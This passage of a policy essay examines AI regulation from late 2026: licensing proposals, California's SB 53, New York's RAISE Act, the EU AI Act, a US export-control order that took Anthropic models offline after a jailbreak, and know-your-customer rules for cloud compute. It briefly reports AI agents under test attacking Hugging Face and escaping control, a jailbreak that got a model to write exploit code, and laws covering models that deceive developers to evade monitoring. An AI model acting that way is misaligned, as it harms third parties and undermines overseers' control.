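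The licensing memo nearly admits this. It notes that individuals can modify a published model with little computing power and post the result anonymously, so a licence for modified models would be "unenforceable practically". It proposes putting most of the effort into chips, training and the first release, and accepting imperfect control afterwards. Howard's conclusion follows only if a government will not accept any leaks, which might be the case if a single copy could let somebody kill millions of people.

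### How many people would need a licence

Supporters of licensing answer most complaints about its reach by pointing to the thresholds. The lowest threshold in the Center for AI Policy's bill was 10^24 FLOP. On Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, a training run of that size would take 1,000 H100s about 39 days and, at their prices, cost at least $1 million. A small company could afford that, but it is far beyond a hobbyist's means. The bill would require only registration and testing for such a run, and it offered fee exemptions for research and open source, as well as support for small businesses.

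Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that such thresholds provide only temporary reassurance. They point out that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also cite Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023, which was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in 60 days. They estimate that this cost under $1 million, based on the lowest rental price they give. At the highest, it would have cost about $2.3 million. Even if the chips had run at their theoretical top speed, the training would have used less than 10^24 FLOP, so the bill would have imposed no requirements on Falcon's developer.

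As chips get cheaper, more people reach a fixed threshold and need permission. Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability while staying below the threshold, which gives the regulator a reason to lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that monitoring data centres would require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and would gain a few years at most. A government that only oversees the current frontier can raise the threshold over time, so cheaper chips would not lead to more people needing permission.

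The Center for AI Policy's bill would have made its rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The agency would have to review its thresholds for high concern each year and fix any that were inadequate, but Mowshowitz objected that it had no duty to relax thresholds that were no longer necessary. Courts could strike down a stricter definition only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. These provisions support the extension claim better than a general suspicion of governments does.

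The risk of evasion also pushes thresholds down. The licensing memo raises the concern that someone could train a model in segments, each too small to need a licence. Regulators can respond by monitoring much smaller facilities than any single frontier run would need. A later plan from ControlAI, a campaign group, would require licences for both training runs above 10^25 FLOP and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second, about 100 H100s at peak speed. On Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, a centre of that size would need more than ten years to complete one licensable run, but it would still have to track its hardware and verify its customers.

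Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications used one company's model, a single flaw could expose all of them, and the model might reject the same job applicants at every firm. A few companies would also set the limits of acceptable speech for everyone who used their chatbots. A licensing rule can be unenforceable and still shut out competitors, because start-ups with investors and lawyers would obey it while criminals and hostile states would not.

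Officials could also misuse the power to refuse permits. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, panels of three officials would score applications partly on the applicant's resources and reputation, using standards that the agency had yet to write. Mowshowitz warned that officials could use this to keep out newcomers, or to deny a permit to someone like Elon Musk. The bill's safeguards included a ban on senior officials owning AI stocks and a right of appeal to the courts, though the courts would have few firm standards to apply. In drug approval, a licence depends on the results of required experiments. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that this model would suit frontier AI if governments applied it simplistically. Mark and Scher write that the US government would have to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models, because due process protects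 that interest.

### What became of the proposals

No member of Congress had sponsored the Center for AI Policy's bill when Chilson wrote about it in mid-2024. The center published a new version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which put more emphasis on testing. Another bill on frontier models, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, reached Congress but expired there.

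Legislators mostly chose disclosure over licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, on making frontier developers write and publish safety frameworks. A federal bill, described in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, would have the government license independent auditors and require each very large developer to hire one. The bill would not require a licence to train or use a model. The United States came closest to licensing models in 2026, when the government used export controls to hold some back without a licensing statute.

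## Laws that bind only large developers

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to write down how they manage the worst risks, follow their own plans and tell the government when something goes badly wrong. None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a model. A government can impose all of these duties without collecting data about the people who use the models.

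### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

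CSIS reported that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. This is probably an undercount, since many developers do not publish their training compute. Judging by Epoch AI's list of the five biggest chip users, the law plausibly covers five to ten companies.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic abilities, what it does when it finds them and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Only large developers face this penalty, so a start-up that trained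 a model above the threshold would have some duties but could not be fined under this clause.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow enough to exclude a fraudster using a chatbot to write emails. It covers deaths or injuries that result from loss of control over a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Finally, it covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as a single event with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in which a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

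SB 53's definition of an incident may be too narrow for the law's purpose. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An attack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion counts as an incident under SB 53 only if the clause on deception applies. California sued OpenAI in November under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

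A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Fixing this would mean inspecting companies more. The lawsuit is about how OpenAI monitored its own experiments, so a stricter rule there would mean watching AI agents more closely, not customers.

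### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53, including both thresholds, the requirement to publish a framework and the definition of an incident, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

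New York, unlike California, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the developer doesn't have to pass a safety test. The office decides what the statement must contain, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power as broad, so officials could expand this requirement more easily than any requirement in SB 53.

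The statement names individuals, but they are investors and staff, not users. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, or did in the past five years, and every developer must name three contacts.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The law firm Steptoe explains that the European Commission can also designate smaller models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. CSIS's figures imply that about 18 models were above the threshold in May 2026.

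The Act has no revenue test. At early-2024 prices, a run of 10^26 operations would cost an estimated $100 million, so a run of 10^25 would cost about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also secure the models and "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents. The legal definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, includes harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and "society as a whole". California's definition includes nothing comparable to harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole.

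These duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break them. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million, while California could seek at most $1 million for each violation. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code if necessary, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

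### What the laws record about users

| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their identity? | No users | The developer, which also names its main owners and contacts | The developer |
| What goes on record? | Safety plans, risk summaries, incidents and whistleblowers' reports | Safety plans, risk summaries, incidents and ownership | Evaluations, risk assessments and incidents, sometimes with a user's prompts |
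| Who can see the record? | The public sees redacted plans; state officials see reports and may pass them to the federal government | The public sees redacted plans; the new office may share reports with other government bodies | Mainly the Commission and national authorities, under confidentiality rules |
| Who can act on it? | The attorney general, through the courts | The attorney general, through the courts, and the office after a hearing | The Commission, subject to review by EU courts |
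| Does it fail if nobody observes individuals? | No | No | Mostly no |

Neither state law requires companies to collect or keep data about their users. The incident forms in both states cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

A company might still hand over a user's details in an emergency. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. A company whose model had helped someone release a nerve agent would presumably name that person. But this duty covers only events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so neither law requires a company to report a user who talks about planning an assault.

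The EU rules come closer to individual monitoring. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, and those that don't sign must satisfy the Commission another way. The code's safety and security chapter lists what an incident report should contain, including the chain of events, the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. If someone misused the model, those inputs are that person's prompts. Companies must redact information protected by other EU laws, including the data protection rules, but an investigator may still need to read the conversation to understand what happened.

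Europe's threshold for reporting is also much lower than California's. According to CSIS, signatories must report a single death within ten days, and harm to one person's health, rights or property within fifteen. Reports about individual users could therefore become fairly routine in Europe but would be extremely rare in California.

### Indirect pressure to watch users

A company that has to prevent misuse needs a way to detect it. The EU code's examples of safety measures include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. For monitoring after release, it suggests privacy-preserving logs and records of users who break the rules, as well as milder methods such as feedback forms and bug bounties. Companies can choose among these, but feedback forms alone would probably not satisfy a regulator if a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen.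 This is the best argument that a rule for developers can lead to monitoring of individuals, even though its text never requires it.

American developers face a weaker version of this pressure. SB 53 sets no minimum level of monitoring. It lets each company design its own framework, then penalizes the company for not following it. A company that promises to scan conversations for questions about weapons therefore can't quietly stop. It can change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

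Reporting duties could even discourage monitoring. California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, and the law sets no standard for how hard developers must look, so a company that monitors less may have less to report. European developers have less opportunity to do this because they must "keep track of" incidents as well as report them.

Other laws limit how much a company can monitor its users. EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, compared with 3 per cent for these developers under the AI Act, so a company that logs everything to satisfy one regulator risks a larger fine from another. The United States has no general federal privacy law that would impose a similar limit. Critics would still need to show that companies have logged more conversations, or kept the logs for longer, since the AI safety laws took effect.

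The pressure to monitor also discourages developers from publishing model weights, because they cannot trace who uses them. None of the three laws bans publishing weights, and SB 53 treats it like any other release. But the EU code lists initially withholding the weights as an example of a safety measure, and a cautious company may find it easier to keep a model on its own servers.

### Do these laws concentrate power?

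Critics can reasonably argue that even disclosure laws favour large companies. Writing frameworks, running evaluations and paying lawyers cost a similar amount whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. CSIS found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave input on all the frameworks it compared, and that the modest bills which became law mirror existing industry practice. A newcomer therefore has to adopt procedures that its largest rivals helped to design.

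Defenders answer that the American thresholds spare newcomers almost entirely. A start-up doesn't need a safety framework under SB 53 until it has both trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in a year. This reply is strong for the two states but weaker for Europe, where a small company can be subject to the full set of duties.

The history of the state bills is also evidence against the idea that big companies wanted rules to shut out competitors. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have required expensive outside evaluations, and CSIS says the RAISE requirement was dropped after fierce industry opposition. The companies seem to have used their influence mainly to make the rules cheaper for themselves.

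Disclosure lets outsiders check powerful companies to some extent. Researchers can compare a company's promises with its conduct, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations. But much of the most useful information goes only to the government. Both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records laws, and developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or national security. Both also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so the public learns more about the companies than about what officials do with the technology.

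The potential for abuse is most worrying in Europe, because the Commission can inspect a model and remove it from the market. An official could use these powers against a disfavoured company. Judicial review and the duty to keep information confidential reduce this risk, but a company might lose months of sales before a court ruled in its favour.

The American record so far favours the defenders on the extension claim. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers SB 53 covers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A state department will instead make yearly recommendations, which only the legislature can act on. Both states also left out the customer checks that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required of computing providers. However, California legislators anticipate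 further legislation for smaller companies in SB 53's findings, and the law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the European Commission can change the EU criteria without a new statute. These changes would extend the rules to more developers, but not to users.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. In June 2026, two House members released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but opposed passing it without changes and wanted narrower pre-emption. The draft's sponsors then narrowed the pre-emption in the FRONTIER Act, which would require large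 developers to hire licensed auditors. Neither version had become law by early December 2026.

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). State AI laws cover many subjects, so EPIC does not necessarily endorse SB 53. Pre-emption also affects centralization. A single federal regulator would spare companies from filing similar reports in several states, but it would leave state attorneys general with less power to act when federal officials protect a favoured company.

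## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's newest models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to recall Anthropic's newest model for being dangerous, and the public could not use it for 18 days. Neither California's law nor New York's gives officials that power. Critics treat the episode as proof of the abuse claim. The order also nearly made Anthropic check the nationality of everyone who used its chatbot.

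### A voluntary programme, then a letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software, an ability that helps both people who repair systems and people who break into them. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and officials can help choose those partners.

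Taking part is voluntary, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, and that Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the same section sets up a government test for when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory scheme would need.

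On 8 June an article in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the disclaimer conceded little, because the administration could not lawfully create a licensing scheme without a statute and the courts would immediately block any attempt. Four days later the Commerce Department issued its order under an existing statute.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that block hacking requests, while Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. American and British officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities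 and, in one case, writing code that exploited one.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It turned off both models for everyone that night.

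### Why everyone lost access

The letter was addressed to one company, but its terms depended on each user's legal status. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export rules a "foreign person" is, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, plus any organisation incorporated elsewhere. This definition applies wherever the user is, so an American on holiday in Rome could keep using Fable 5, but an Italian tourist could not use it in New York. To block only foreign persons, Anthropic would have had to check passports or immigration papers for a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Business customers would have had to do the same for their staff.

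Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the "net effect" of the order was that it had to disable the models for all customers. The company later explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

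The outcome might have been different with a month's notice, since a company facing a long ban on foreign users could decide that checking every user's nationality was cheaper than losing all its sales. The law firm Greenberg Traurig has already told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. This is legal advice and not yet common practice, but it shows how an order to one company could lead others to collect data on individuals.

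The rule in Lutnick's letter could not work selectively without identifying individuals, so the necessity claim holds for the letter but not for the aim behind it. Withdrawing the model kept it from foreign spies without passport checks, though Americans lost access too. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the order focused on foreign nationals most likely because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. An ordinary power to suspend an unsafe product would have required no information about users, so in this case a law written for AI safety could have been less intrusive than the one officials used.

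Anthropic had started keeping more user data before the letter arrived. It required customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days. It said this change was losing it goodwill among customers but would help it study and stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Critics of AI safety can fairly cite this as a company storing more conversations for safety reasons. However, Anthropic presented the change as part of its own defences and did not attribute it to any law.

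### The terms of the return

Officials and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the danger. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But an official also told the news site Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026), a condition that Anthropic could not have met by changing Fable's filters.

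Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed no unusual capability. In its tests, every other model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company had an interest in that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. The letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. The change reduced the need to check individuals, since nationality no longer mattered inside those organisations, but it increased central control because officials were now choosing a private company's customers.

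The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless coding requests as well. The company also made several commitments:

- It will give the government expanded early access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards.
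- It will notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research and government testing.
- It will work with officials and competitors on a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic was already doing some of this work. It did not say whether its misuse notices would identify users, an important question for privacy.

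Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any approval requirement. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

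### GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

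OpenAI agreed to a request to wait, although no export letter forced it to. Two weeks earlier, a competitor had lost its best product for refusing a request. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this implicit threat makes the programme "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank with very different politics, reached the same conclusion on the day GPT-5.6 launched. The delays were short, at 12 days for GPT-5.6 and 18 for Fable 5.

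The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that month that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covers, who may see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

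Under a published licensing law, a company can at least find out whether it needs permission and what it has to prove. The Center for AI Policy's bill, despite its faults, also gave rejected applicants a right to appeal. Under an unpublished framework, a developer may not know why officials are holding back its model, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat its rivals the same way. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, while leaving out the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public might not find out if it did.

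### The earlier fight over surveillance

When Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department over the "supply chain risk" designation. The department had imposed it in February, after the company refused to let Claude be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous killing. The designation effectively barred defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

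According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. But Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) noted on 15 June, four months after the designation, that it remained in force. The Al Habtoor Research Centre describes cases in two separate federal courts, which probably explains how Anthropic could win before one judge and still be designated. The injunction that EFF reported was therefore a weaker check than it first appears.

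Before the export letter, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote an essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, that used this dispute to argue against AI safety regulation in general. He thinks the Pentagon had every right to stop buying from Anthropic, because a military has good reason to worry about depending on a supplier that can cut it off. But he objects to the government's threat to destroy the company's business with other customers.

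Patel argues that it did so with statutes that have nothing to do with AI. Congress created the supply-chain power in 2018 to keep parts made by the Chinese company Huawei out of military hardware. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. If officials can stretch those laws this far, Patel expects them to do much worse with a law written for AI. He says terms like "catastrophic risk", "autonomy risk" and "threats to national security" would give a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". Such a leader could call a model manipulative for criticizing the president's tariffs, or a security threat for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

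Patel's concern about vague legal wording has a good precedent. After 2001, the NSA used a power to collect records "relevant" to an investigation to gather the phone records of practically everyone in America, with a secret court's approval. AI would also make surveillance data far more useful. Patel estimates that a model could examine one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million American security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold every year.

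The argument applies to some laws more than others, depending on their wording. SB 53 defines a catastrophe so narrowly that an official could hardly use it against a chatbot for expressing opinions about tariffs. The EU's reference to harm to "society as a whole" is much closer to the kind of wording Patel fears.

Patel also lists other ways a president can hurt an AI company, such as antitrust cases, permits for the power plants that data centres need, and pressure on its suppliers through their own federal contracts. This somewhat weakens his conclusion, because a government that already has these powers gains less from another one. He answers that an AI regulator would hold power over what governments will most want to control. He would rather ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and limit how the government itself may use AI. Hacking is already a crime, though, and prosecutors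 generally act after an attack. Patel acknowledges that some regulation is probably inevitable and says he does not know how to design it safely.

### An abused safety power or a missing one

Free-market critics saw the June order as confirming Patel's warning. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI laboratories that it can use whenever someone finds a vulnerability. Before the executive order, the James Madison Institute had warned that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions that may start out benign and end up restricting speech. Anthropic's commitments fit the first half of that prediction, since it promised the government access, staff and computing power while its main product was offline. But those commitments all concern security, and nothing public suggests that officials demanded changes to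 what Claude says about politics.

Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that same month for such a power, based on outside testing and protected against political favouritism. Rozenshtein and the Brennan Center also want Congress to set standards.

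Nobody has established that the letter was retaliation, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that officials acted arbitrarily. The timing is suspicious, the defence secretary publicly celebrated, and no official ordered GPT-5.5 offline even though it could do the same things in Anthropic's tests. That unequal treatment supports the abuse claim. But the complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the controls ended within three weeks, and OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, soon had to delay a model too. Conner, a severe critic, concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate".

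The government used export control law, not an AI safety statute. The letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia. The executive order's testing process did not yet exist. The episode shows that officials can act on a safety rationale without a safety law and without publishing their evidence. It does not show that laws like SB 53 lead to abuse, because repealing every state AI law would not have kept Fable 5 online.

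The letter's legal theory may matter more than the letter itself. The Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the cloud was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that someone who types a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can train a copy of a model from enough of its answers. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the one behind the supply-chain designation.

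A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Mayer Brown warns that if the theory survives, the department could apply it to many other cloud products that foreigners use, especially security tools. That would extend controls from chips and weights to ordinary online services, and each new order could raise the same problem of sorting users by nationality.

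Anthropic's remedy also has a gap, because a new statute with clear standards would not prevent another letter like Lutnick's unless Congress also restricted the older powers. Otherwise a president who could not meet the new standards could go back to export control. Conner's proposal addresses this by requiring disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". Patel's objection to creating the power at all would remain, but officials could no longer avoid the safeguards by choosing a different law.

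## Identity checks on customers of cloud computing and restricted models

In June 2026 Anthropic had to shut out all its users because it could not tell which of them were foreign. More than two years earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed that cloud companies find out which of their own customers were foreign. They would do this through *know-your-customer* (KYC) checks, a requirement from banking law that sellers verify who their customers are.

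### From bank accounts to rented chips

An American bank must identify each new customer and, if the customer is a company, the people who own it. For as long as the account stays open, the bank must also watch it for unusual activity, look harder at it if the customer is risky, and report anything suspicious to the Treasury.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed identity checks on customers of companies that rent out AI chips. The checks would apply only to customers whose total use approached the compute needed to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can calculate this total from their billing records without looking at customers' code or data. The provider would get warnings as a customer neared the threshold, for example at 50 and 80 per cent.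 On reaching it, the customer would have to pass the check or lose access.

The provider would collect a company's incorporation papers and the names of its directors. For key staff and major owners, it might also collect a date of birth, home address, nationality and government ID number. It would report high-risk customers, such as those on the US export blacklist. This is personal data, but it concerns people who run organisations that spend tens of millions of dollars on compute. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either very little compute or an enormous amount, and buyers of that much usually have to negotiate with a sales team.

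Egan and Heim's scheme would miss some dangerous models, such as specialised ones that could help someone design a chemical weapon, because these need little compute. Egan and Heim reject a threshold low enough to include such models because the scheme would then collect too much information to be useful. But they also suggest a tiered system, with a light check on every cloud customer and the full check only at the frontier. Critics can fairly object to the light check.

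### The rule of January 2024

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, combined two executive orders with different aims. President Trump's order of January 2021 addressed foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators arrive. President Biden's order of October 2023 added foreigners who rent servers to train large AI models.

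The identity checks applied regardless of how much computing power a customer used. They covered any service that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software, including free trials. Providers would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, which identify internet connections. For a company, they would also need details of anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25 per cent. The bureau left out national identity numbers because it considered collecting them unduly burdensome.

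Providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers before opening an account, and record the date and time of each visit. They would keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, so that police could consult them.

The AI part of the rule was narrower. A provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer who was training a large model that could help with hacking. The report would identify the customer and give the training run's estimated number of operations, its expected dates and the measures protecting the model's weights. The bureau planned to define "large" later.

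The rule treated wilful ignorance as knowledge, so a provider could not avoid this duty by choosing not to investigate. Each provider would also have to describe the tools it used to detect training runs, so it would need to monitor how customers used its machines, though not necessarily what was on them. Wilful violations could bring a $1 million fine or, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

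### Why a rule about foreigners reaches everyone

A cloud company cannot tell which of its customers are foreign without asking all of them. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include large cloud companies, told the department that the rule would force providers to verify every actual or potential customer. The bureau said providers would not have to verify Americans, but the draft required "reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity" of anyone who claimed to be American, which comes close to verification.

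Civil libertarians worried about the documents customers would have to show. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) argued that because foreign visitors can get American driver's licences, providers would want passports or green cards, and many would keep copies to show auditors. This somewhat overstates the problem. Unlike the 2026 order to Anthropic, the draft rule counted anyone located in the United States as a "U.S. person", so a provider could have checked location instead of citizenship. Still, customers can disguise their location online, and a provider facing criminal penalties would probably ask for a document anyway.

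The department's cost estimate assumed that each provider would handle 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year under the rule and spend about 20 minutes on each. That number of accounts looks far too low for a company the size of Amazon, even if it only had to check foreign customers.

### The objections

The Center for Democracy & Technology's main legal objection was to the training reports. Under the Stored Communications Act, the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to make a cloud company hand over customer details. The rule would have required companies to send the same details automatically. The group supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers, but asked the department to drop the reports or limit them to companies the Act doesn't cover. It also wanted providers to destroy proof of a customer's American status promptly after checking it.

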